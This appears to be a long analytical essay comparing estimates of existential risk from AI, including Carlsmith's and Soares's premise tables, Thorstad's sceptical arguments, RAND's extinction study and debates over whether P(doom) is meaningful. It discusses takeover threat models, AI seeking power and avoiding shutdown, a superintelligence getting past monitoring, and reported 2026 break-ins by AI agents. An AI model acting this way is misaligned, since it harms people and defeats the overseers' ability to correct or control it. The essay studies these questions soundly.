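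Christiano's view doesn't imply that failure is likely overall. If three approaches each had an independent 40% chance of working, at least one would work about 78% of the time. But if all three depended on, say, people being able to tell good AI research from bad, they might fail together, and the chance that at least one works would stay close to 40%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

People who think catastrophe is likely argue that careful analysts reach low numbers by splitting the catastrophe into many steps, giving each one a moderate probability in order to seem reasonable, and multiplying. This method gives a low answer almost regardless of the subject. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

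Suppose a new restaurant has an 80% chance of surviving its first year. Ten years at 80% give

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11,

or an 11% chance of lasting a decade. But suppose that half of new restaurants are well run and have a 97% chance of surviving any given year, while the other half are badly run and have a 63% chance. The average for the first year is still 80%. The badly run ones soon close, however, so a restaurant that has lasted nine years is almost certainly well run and has about a 96% chance of lasting a tenth. The true share that last a decade is

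0.5 × 0.97¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The 11% is wrong because it uses the first year's 80% for every later year. Multiplying is fine if each probability accounts for what the earlier steps would reveal. People find this hard because they have to imagine having already been surprised several times and decide what they would then believe.

The standard example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the path to the nomination into six stages, gave Trump about even odds at each, and got roughly 2%. Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was too low, but surviving the early stages would have shown that he was a stronger candidate than Silver supposed, and so raised his odds at the later ones.

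Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, suspected Carlsmith of the same mistake. Assigning even odds to every step gives about 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the multi-step method.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do need many separate things to happen. His example was winning the lottery and soon afterwards being struck by lightning during a shark attack, which anyone should break into parts. He thought his own argument had at least two or three separate parts. How easy alignment is, for instance, has little to do with when advanced AI arrives. But he accepted that several of his probabilities could rise together if he discovered that Yudkowsky was right about AI in general.

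Carlsmith's numbers give the charge only limited support. His three-premise version gave 4.6%, slightly below the 5.1% from his six-premise version. If the number of steps were driving his answer, the three-premise figure should have been about eight times higher than the six-premise one. This is not a clean test, because he knew one answer when he worked out the other. Soares also tried both versions and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He took the difference as a sign that he, too, had set some of the later probabilities too low. But that eight-point difference is much smaller than the difference between his estimates and Carlsmith's.

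### What Soares and Carlsmith disagree about

Their estimates for the three-premise version, with 2070 as the deadline, were:

| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building the dangerous kind of AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe systems in use disempower humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% |
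| All three | 4.6% | 77% |

Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. Soares assigns the first premise 85% rather than Carlsmith's 65%, which raises the total by only about a third. His higher estimate for the second premise nearly triples the total, and his higher estimate for the third multiplies it by almost five.

On the second premise, Soares compared hoping that alignment will be easy to hoping that one's code has no bugs. His argument required only that solving alignment take longer than the time between the first sufficiently capable AI and the first reckless use of one, not that it be extraordinarily hard. He also pointed out that evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet humans invented condoms. Carlsmith found this analogy weak because developers, unlike evolution, can watch for the problem. He expected them to have years of experience with fairly advanced systems, during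 which they could gradually give AI more responsibility and take it back when something went wrong.

Soares and Carlsmith disagreed most about whether people would learn from a bad accident. Soares thought an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to able to kill everyone, so humanity might never get a warning on that scale. He also didn't expect people to use such a warning well. He counted COVID-19 as a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and bet that the world would still not stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed out that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were far smaller disasters and still provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people, he expected research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that this might change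 things but thought an accident of that size was too unlikely to count on.

The break-ins of 2026 were a public warning, which the runner in Yudkowsky's fog analogy could not expect, but they were too small to test Soares's claim about trillion-dollar accidents. The response has also been modest. According to Patel, Christiano was still trying in November to persuade companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft.

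Developments since the exchange have favored Soares's estimate of the first premise. He said that most of his hope of survival came from the possibility that advanced AI was further off than he expected. Setting that premise to 100% raises his total to about 90%, but Carlsmith's only to 7%. Choosing between these totals therefore requires judging how hard alignment is and how well people would respond to failures. One reader of the exchange thought neither man had settled how hard alignment is and concluded that this should rule out strong confidence in disaster, but the same uncertainty should also rule out strong confidence in safety.

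### The same arithmetic in reverse

Critics can accuse the people who named the multiple-stage fallacy of committing it themselves. If survival requires ten things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the probability of survival is about 11% and the probability of catastrophe is about 89%. If the ten were instead steps that must all happen for disaster to occur, with the same 80% chance each, the risk would be about 11%.

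Carlsmith restated his argument as a list of ways to survive, any one of which would be enough. Soares objected that such a list forces a high estimate of the chance of survival. If there are six independent ways to survive and each has even odds of working, the chance that at least one works is 63 in 64. The same objection applies to a list of failures, any one of which would kill everyone.

His remedy was to write a chain for each side and then reconcile them. In his illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture that takes the problem seriously in order to survive. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which were not his own estimates, give a 22.5% chance of survival.

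Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three. Researchers might solve an easy problem in ten years, for example. If survival is certain when all three conditions hold and still 40% likely when any of them fails, the total becomes

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.40 ≈ 0.54.

The 40% is invented, but it illustrates how much the "any failure is fatal" argument depends on having no second chance. If monitoring can catch a badly trained AI, or other AI systems can help to contain it, then a catastrophe requires several safeguards to fail together. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence could get past all of them, since people would have designed them against weaker opponents. That is a serious reason to doubt the safeguards, but it depends on how large and sudden the jump in ability will be, and counting the ways to fail cannot establish that.

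### What this view implies for the other pathways

If takeover by misaligned AI is likely and comes first, the other pathways matter mainly in futures where alignment succeeds. Suppose an AI-enabled power grab would have a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a future without a takeover. Someone who gives takeover an 8% chance should then give catastrophe from a power grab about 18%, and would rank the power grab first. With takeover at 50%, the power grab figure falls to 10%, and with takeover at 90% it falls to 2%, even though the chance in a future without a takeover is still 20%.

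Preventing takeover would make the other dangers more important. If better alignment research cut the chance of takeover from 50% to 40%, the chance of a catastrophic power grab would rise from 10% to 12%, because takeover would be less likely to happen first. The combined risk would fall by eight percentage points instead of ten.

This view weakens the case for gradual disempowerment most, because that pathway needs years in which AI systems replace people without seizing control. Patel reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. That would leave little time for a slow decline. An engineered pandemic or a coup could still come before a takeover, since neither needs superintelligence, so a high probability of later takeover is no reason to discount them.

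## The view that the probabilities are far lower

Some informed people put the risk of a misaligned takeover at about a tenth of Carlsmith's original 5%, and a few put it thousands of times lower. Most of them accept that AI can do serious damage. They doubt that it will become overwhelmingly powerful, that it will seek lasting control over humanity, or that it could get it if it tried. Many also think that a prediction this dramatic should start with a very low probability.

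### One in five million

When Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review Carlsmith's report, the philosopher David Thorstad put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. That was in 2021. Carlsmith published the reviewers' numbers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and two other reviewers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel, also came out below 1%:

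| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the dangerous kind of AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 25% | 30% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 40% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 50% | 30% |
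| This grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered | 40% | 20% | 30% | 0.5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 75% | 98% |
| All six | 5% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.00002% |
| All six, with the first two at 100% | 10% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 0.00015% |

Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel reached low totals partly because they doubted that the dangerous kind of AI would be feasible by 2070. That doubt now has little support, and without it both totals rise above 1%, as the bottom row shows. Anyone who estimated half a percent mainly because advanced AI seemed far off therefore needs a different reason for that estimate.

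Thorstad's total also rises, but only to about one in 680,000. He was more confident than Carlsmith that such AI would be feasible. His estimate is tiny because he gave a 0.1% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build, and a 0.5% chance that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into permanent disempowerment. In his review, he asked for a better argument that AI would seek power at all.

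The 0.1% is hard to defend now that people inside the leading companies say nobody has an adequate plan for aligning superintelligence. But if it is raised to 20%, the first two premises are set to 100%, and his other numbers stay the same, the total is still only 0.03%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the 0.5%, and no event has shown how a disaster on that scale would develop.

Thorstad has not replaced the figure in his later papers or in a long interview from October 2025, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. In the interview, he said that the risk is "a lot lower than people think it is", but he was reluctant to forecast AI. He pointed out that sceptics had embarrassed themselves too, by insisting that AI would never do something it then did six months later. In his papers, he argues that nobody has made a good enough case for a high probability.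 That claim is much weaker than an estimate of one in five million, and a reader could accept it and still put the risk at 1%.

### Explosive growth

Many arguments for catastrophe assume that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is vastly more intelligent than people. Thorstad (2024) calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

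Thorstad expects growth to slow well before that, partly because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them. A single slow step can also hold back growth. If nine-tenths of a job becomes instant and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole job gets only ten times faster. Better AI needs mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide.

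Bostrom's model divides the effort going into AI by the difficulty of improving it. Suppose the effort is proportional to the AI's own intelligence *I*, and the difficulty is proportional to *I* raised to some power *b*. The growth rate is then

dI/dt = k × I / Iᵇ = k × I¹⁻ᵇ,

where *k* is a constant. If the difficulty never changes, *b* is zero and growth is exponential. If improvement gets easier as AI gets smarter, *b* is negative and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. If improvement gets harder, *b* is positive and growth is slower than exponential. Bostrom used −1, on the grounds that computers had kept doubling in capacity with roughly constant research effort. Thorstad replies that the effort behind those doublings rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, which points to a positive *b*.

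AI agents now do much of the programming and some of the research at the companies that build them, so the feedback loop has started. But Thorstad had already granted, for the sake of argument, that AI might approach human intelligence. He denies that rapid growth will continue for long enough, and two years of fast progress cannot settle that. He compares AI's growth to that of world population, which rose so quickly in the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would reach infinity by 2026. Recent AI progress has also required enormous increases in spending on chips, as one would expect if improvements are getting harder to find.

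Linear gains in ratings can be decisive, so another of Thorstad's arguments is less reassuring than it seems. He notes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in, for example, chess and Go ratings. But a chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, and one rated 800 points above about 99%. An AI that gained a few hundred points a year on such a scale would soon be almost unbeatable, even without an intelligence explosion.

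A takeover does not require an intelligence explosion either, and Thorstad accepts that Carlsmith's argument works without one. But Thorstad says Carlsmith then has more to prove. If AI improves slowly, rival systems and governments have time to respond, and a less capable AI has to win by ordinary means such as hacking, money and persuasion. Thorstad adds that a distant threat gives people less reason to act today, but this point is much weaker now than it was in 2024. The break-ins of 2026 showed that AI agents can hack, but Thorstad observes that even firing every nuclear weapon in a deliberate attempt to kill everyone would probably fall far short of existential catastrophe.

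### How much power AI would want

Carlsmith expects AI systems to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) thinks this conflates claims of very different strength. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Catastrophe would require AI systems to want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

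Training can give an AI the wrong goal. Researchers once rewarded a system for the height of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, and it learned to stand the red brick on end. Thorstad doubts that such errors become catastrophic as systems grow more capable. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which was already far from the best model, whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

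Alexander Turner and colleagues also published a mathematical argument in 2021. Suppose an AI can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Of all the ways to arrange its rewards among the four outcomes, only a quarter give shutdown the largest reward. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result and conjectured that AI systems would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

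Thorstad replies by adding a sealed area called Dreamland, where the AI can do any number of harmless things, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. With a hundred such outcomes, the same counting implies that nearly every AI would go to Dreamland. A clever AI would presumably see that Dreamland is much the same as being switched off, but then the number of outcomes doesn't predict what it will do. Similarly, a decent person isn't likely to harm an old woman crossing the road just because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

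This is a strong objection to the theorem as a forecast, because developers don't choose an AI's goals by shuffling. The GPT-4o example is weaker, because a model's moral understanding is not enough to make it behave well. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July could almost certainly have explained why breaking in is wrong. But those models were reckless in pursuing a task, and nobody has yet tested whether training could produce an AI that wants permanent control over humanity.

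### Grace's counterarguments

Katja Grace addressed a wider range of arguments in a 2022 essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. The basic case is that superhuman AI will pursue goals, that those goals will be bad for people, and that the AI will be able to achieve them. Grace offers objections to each claim but does not use them to estimate a probability.

She points out that "pursuing goals" can mean more than one thing. Businesses want AI that finishes tasks, such as booking a trip or running a warehouse. These tasks don't require a system that ranks every possible future and pushes the world towards the one it ranks highest, and that kind of system would have the most reason to take over. AI agents have become far more independent since 2022, so the claim that useful AI will pursue goals at all now looks right, but most of the AI that companies sell is still built to finish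 tasks.

Grace also questions how far an AI's values would be from human ones. Image generators learned to draw convincing faces from examples, even though nobody can write down the rules for what makes a face look human and small mistakes look horrible. An AI might learn human values equally well. People's values also differ from one another, and a small difference needn't ruin the future. Language models' skill at working out what people mean has strengthened this argument, but it doesn't resolve how to get a model to act on what it understands, a problem the break-ins exposed.

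Grace's doubts about the power of intelligence start from human history. People dominate other animals largely because they cooperate and pass on knowledge, and the cleverest individuals rarely end up ruling everyone else. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement, since no amount of intelligence can beat perfect play at noughts and crosses. These are good reasons not to assume that enough intelligence can achieve anything. But AI systems can cooperate and share knowledge too, and groups of agents were already doing so in summer 2026. Thousands of copies that pool what they learn would have the same advantage that she credits for human success.

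She adds that the basic case also seems to imply that corporations would have taken over the world, which they haven't. A large corporation can do things no individual can, and it pursues profit, which is not quite what humanity wants. One answer is that corporations, like rulers, still depend on people who can refuse to cooperate, so the comparison becomes less reassuring as AI replaces those people.

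### RAND's study of extinction

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried in its May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They used existing research on nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale changes to the climate) to work out what killing everyone by each method would require.

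Nuclear war looked very unlikely to cause human extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and spread out for the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone. Pathogens were more worrying, but a combination of diseases that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, many of them isolated, and the AI would need to find them. Geoengineering could make the planet uninhabitable if an AI released hundreds of millions of tonnes of gases that trap thousands of times more heat than carbon dioxide. But it would have to manufacture them on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it.

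The researchers could not rule out extinction by AI, but they thought it would be extremely hard to bring about. The AI would have to aim to cause human extinction, gain control of important physical systems, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. According to The Sociable, the overall finding was that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, and ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* adds that Vermeer still wants stronger safety measures. The break-ins of 2026 make it easier to believe that AI could get into important systems, but they are not evidence that it could run power stations and chip factories without people, which may be the hardest requirement.

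RAND's result is most informative about the risk from misuse. A terrorist group could release a pathogen but would have little chance of hunting down 800,000 scattered survivors, so existential catastrophe would depend on whether the survivors could rebuild. The result is much less informative about takeover, because an AI that already controlled the world could keep the survivors powerless or never attack anyone at all.

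Concern has been moving towards outcomes other than extinction. Hutchinson (2026) describes this change among people who prioritise the long-run future in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* She suggests that more promising alignment research, faster AI progress and worries about American government may explain it. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic problem is how much power AI will give to anyone, and that many people wrongly dismiss the whole danger because they find rogue AI implausible. Thorstad's arguments are also almost entirely about AI that acts against its makers' wishes. In the October interview he said he had become more worried about authoritarianism, though he meant present governments rather than hypothetical AI regimes.

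### Base rates

A base rate is how often something happens in a group of similar cases, called a reference class. People have often predicted that a new technology would end the world, and it never has. Species also rarely vanish quickly. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and if the yearly chance of extinction had been one in 100,000, they would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting this long. The true rate has therefore probably been lower, at less than about 0.1% a century.

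In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad (2025) makes a more general argument for starting with a low probability. Countless detailed predictions about the far future contradict one another, so nearly all of them must be false. For example, nobody has disproved that everyone will one day be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, but this prediction deserves almost no probability. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad was criticising, replied that such invented scenarios are far less credible than the claims they are supposed to resemble. That judgement still needs supporting reasons, which Thorstad asks for.

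The record of failed predictions of human extinction is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to count one that came true. Humanity's 300,000 years of survival are better evidence, but mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of academic research on the subject, treats nuclear weapons, AI and engineered biology as new threats created by human activity. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years and with capable AI agents for only a few.

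Other reference classes give much higher numbers. Species that met a more capable rival have often done badly. For example, the Neanderthals and many large animals disappeared as modern humans spread across the world. The analogy with AI is imperfect, because Neanderthals did not build modern humans to be useful to them and could not test them first or switch them off. AI resembles a new technology in some ways and a new competitor in others, and the choice between those two classes can change the starting probability by a factor of a hundred or more.

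A low initial probability can also rise quickly. Someone who starts at one in 1,000 would reach 3% after seeing evidence that is about 30 times more likely in a world headed for catastrophe than in a safe one. The arrival of capable AI agents is weaker evidence than that, because most safe futures with advanced AI would also contain them. If someone had expected AI to stall in half of the safe futures, ruling those out would only double the odds of catastrophe. Discovering that a model was hiding a plan to take permanent control would be much stronger evidence.

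## The view that no meaningful number can be given

If choosing one reference class over another can change a starting probability a hundredfold, the resulting number may be of little use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on it. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, on the website AI as Normal Technology, they offer no low estimate to counter the high ones, because they think nobody has a sound way to produce either.

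### Three ways to get a probability

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can count past cases, calculate from a trusted theory, or appeal to their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for AI.

Car insurers estimate risk by counting past cases, and they can tolerate estimates that might shift by 20% depending on which drivers they include. People have tried to estimate AI risk in the same way, using animal extinctions, industrial revolutions and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or lose control of it. They are right about the question as a whole, but past cases can still inform parts of it. For example, Carlsmith drew on nuclear accidents when considering how governments would react to an AI disaster.

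Astronomers can calculate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact, though nobody has seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extend the pattern to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems, companies and governments will behave. Even a good model could not supply the probability that it is wrong, so any allowance for that is also a guess.

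One reader of the essay also pointed out that an asteroid estimate can leave out any attempt to deflect the asteroid and so show the danger if nobody acts, but AI has no such baseline because companies make their products controllable as part of ordinary business. Two people's P(doom)s may differ only because they assume different amounts of safety work.

That leaves judgement, which a forecaster might defend by pointing to a good record on other questions. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary scoring barely penalizes people who overstate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, showing that the first is better would take about a hundred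 million questions under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

Those totals are so large partly because hardly any of the imagined questions concern rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, whereas if 1% were right, at least one would happen about 95% of the time. So asking enough questions about rare events does reveal a habit of overstating their probability. But no such test can show that the skill carries over to human extinction caused by AI, and this part of their argument is much harder to answer.

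They also argue that published estimates may be too high, partly because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to go into AI research. They set aside reasons why estimates may be too low, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should bear the burden of proof. That may be a good rule for governments, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these numbers in public policy, though they accept forecasting as research or as a help to private decisions. They argue that a government that limits what people may do owes them reasons they could not reasonably reject, and that a forecaster's hunch does not meet that standard. They also doubt that the numbers communicate much. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and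 Kapoor would keep that label for a figure about a thousand times lower, or roughly 0.015%. Without the numbers, though, it would be harder to see how differently they and Khan use the term.

### What a single number leaves out

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asks what such forecasts are for. He retells a story about planners at a big mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their figure could have been perfectly accurate and still not have helped, because they never asked whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles.

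A P(doom) that covers several pathways has the same weakness. Two governments might both accept an estimate of 10%, one because it fears misaligned takeover and the other because it fears a coup by people who control AI. Putting all advanced AI under central control might reduce the first danger and increase the second. But this supports giving each pathway its own number as much as it supports giving none.

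Harford adds that the usual way to keep forecasters honest is to define the event, set a deadline and wait. This works poorly for human extinction, because no one would be alive to check a forecast that came true. He sees more value in forecasting smaller AI disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people, because people can check those forecasts, which might also be informative about larger disasters.

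Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the related complaint that no outcome could show that a P(doom) of 30% was mistaken. If AI goes well, the forecaster can point to the other 70%. The same is true of a single 30% forecast of rain, but meteorologists make thousands of forecasts and can check whether it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance. The complaint is weaker against an estimate built from separate steps, like Carlsmith's, than against a bare number, because events can show that one of the steps was wrong.

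A more basic problem is that nobody can list all the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the possible events are unknown. It proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios while insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

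This is a good reason to distrust a total reached by adding up a list of pathways, since the list may be missing one. It is less of a problem for an overall probability estimated directly, just as a homeowner can judge whether a house will be standing in fifty years without listing every way it could fall.

### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, would keep numbers but report more of them. He separates uncertainty due to randomness from uncertainty due to ignorance. Someone about to roll an ordinary die faces only randomness. He thinks most of the uncertainty about AI is due to ignorance, and that a single probability hides this.

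He imagines a six-sided die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that nobody has looked at. How likely is a roll to land on a star?

- The strength of the evidence for a star is 1/6, because one side definitely has one. Lohn calls this Belief.
- What remains after removing the evidence against a star is 4/6, because only two sides are definitely blank. He calls this Plausibility.
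- A natural estimate of the probability is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen sides. If someone looked at them, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the probability.

Lohn describes an expert's view of AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. He calculates the probability from the first two alone:

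p = C / (C + N).

Two experts who both say 25% could then be in very different positions:

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die with three unseen sides | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Expert with almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 25% |

The expert with no ignorance is like someone who has seen every side of a four-sided die and found one star, so further study would not change the 25%. The other expert has almost no evidence, and the little there is leans three to one against catastrophe, so one good experiment could move the estimate almost anywhere. A government would have good reason to start preparing for disaster if the 25% came from the first expert, but funding research would be more urgent if it came from the second. Carlsmith's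 5% is closer to the second expert's estimate, since his optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave such different totals.

Lohn compares sceptics who put the risk of extinction at 0.1% with a worried group who put it at 25%. Both groups could have the same Belief in extinction, 0.0005, but the sceptics would have much more evidence against it, at 0.4995 compared with 0.0015 for the worried group. Their disagreement would then be about the case for safety.

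But the formula for probability would give 100% for an expert who assigned 0.001 to catastrophe, nothing to no catastrophe and 0.999 to ignorance. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would avoid this, but it would also raise the second expert's probability from 25% to 49.9%. When ignorance is this large, the probability depends more on the conversion rule than on the evidence.

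Combining experts is no easier. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each view is ignorance, their combined Belief is

1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32,

which is higher than either expert's own figure. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives 0.042 for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn acknowledges that such differences are a serious shortcoming, and that his method still asks experts to put numbers on things nobody knows. His practical advice needs none of this arithmetic. He wants officials who ask for a probability to ask two more questions: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

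### Policies that work under more than one view

Governments could look for policies that work reasonably well whichever view of AI is right, instead of trying to improve the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, April 2025). They expect AI to spread gradually through society, as electricity did, but they don't expect to persuade everyone who thinks superintelligence is coming. So they favour policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions were wrong. Their examples include protecting whistleblowers, requiring developers to be open about high-stakes systems, and building early warning systems.

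Many such policies exist. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), written with people behind a well-known scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, found substantial agreement on what governments should do in the near term. In a later guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor again urged governments to prepare for surprises instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

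The approach is less helpful when policies conflict. Letting anyone download powerful models spreads power widely and helps people defend themselves, which is valuable if AI is a normal technology, but it could be disastrous if a model could become an uncontrollable superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work. They recommend that governments cautiously favour openness for now and get better at changing course.

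In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that measures need stronger justification if they act before anyone has shown harm, restrict people who are not responsible for it, or bypass the normal process of government. They think restricting access to dangerous capabilities would help for only a few months, because openly available models soon catch up. Better screening of synthetic biology orders, by contrast, would make an attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI.

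Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for openness fits poorly with being ready to change course, because a government can lift a restriction but nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. They worry that emergency powers over AI would become permanent and keep growing. That has happened with other powers, but court rulings and executive action eventually reversed one of their own examples, the American government's controls on encryption software.

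*Radical Optionality* argues for keeping options open by building governments' capacity to deal with many possible kinds of advanced AI. It also warns that waiting for the uncertainty to clear has its own risks.

### Whether every choice contains a number

The standard reply to people who refuse to give a probability is that they use one anyway. Suppose releasing a model would bring a benefit of 1 if it stayed under control and a loss of 20 if it did not. With a probability *p* of losing control, release is worthwhile on average only if

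1 × (1 − p) > 20 × p,

which means that *p* must be below 1/21, or about 4.8%. Officials who release the model are acting as if the risk is lower than that. If they refuse to state a number, nobody can see this assumption or challenge it.

The reply is somewhat persuasive against Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in 2024 that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is also a judgement about probability, and it has no better reference class or theory behind it than the estimates they criticise. One reader told them that uncertainty applies in both directions, and asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible but not have to be helpful if it is high.

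But a decision is weaker evidence of an official's probability than the reply suggests. The 4.8% is only an upper limit, and it depends on the values attached to each outcome. An official might also think the risk is 10% and still allow the release because they believe the state has no right to forbid it, so it would be wrong to infer a low probability from that decision.

People may also be able to make decisions without settling on a single probability. Some philosophers and statisticians represent a person's uncertainty with a range, or more exactly a set of probabilities, which they call an imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with an untossed coin of unknown bias. A single probability of heads would be 50% for both coins, while a range can be exactly 50% for the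 tested coin and 0 to 100% for the other. Ranges can also preserve disagreement within a committee that an average would hide.

Someone who puts the probability of losing control of the model between 1% and 20% does not implicitly hold a single probability below 4.8%. Release looks good at 1% and bad at 20%, so the probabilities alone do not determine whether to release the model. To that extent, imprecise probabilities answer the reply.

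The philosopher Adam Elga thinks they create a worse problem. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes two bets on the same claim, one offered straight after the other:

| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Someone with a single probability will always take at least one of the bets, because bet A is attractive below 60% and bet B above 40%. For someone whose range is 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so this person could turn down both and give up a certain $5. A government could make the same mistake by refusing to pay for safeguards because the risk might be only 1%, then refusing to release a useful model because the risk might be 20%.

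One answer is to treat the two bets as a package and take at least one. But then the decision about bet B depends on the person's earlier decision about bet A, which has no effect on what bet B pays. Another answer is to act on the midpoint of the range, here 45%. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of using a range, because evidence too vague to support an exact probability would still support an exact price for every bet. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person may turn down both bets.

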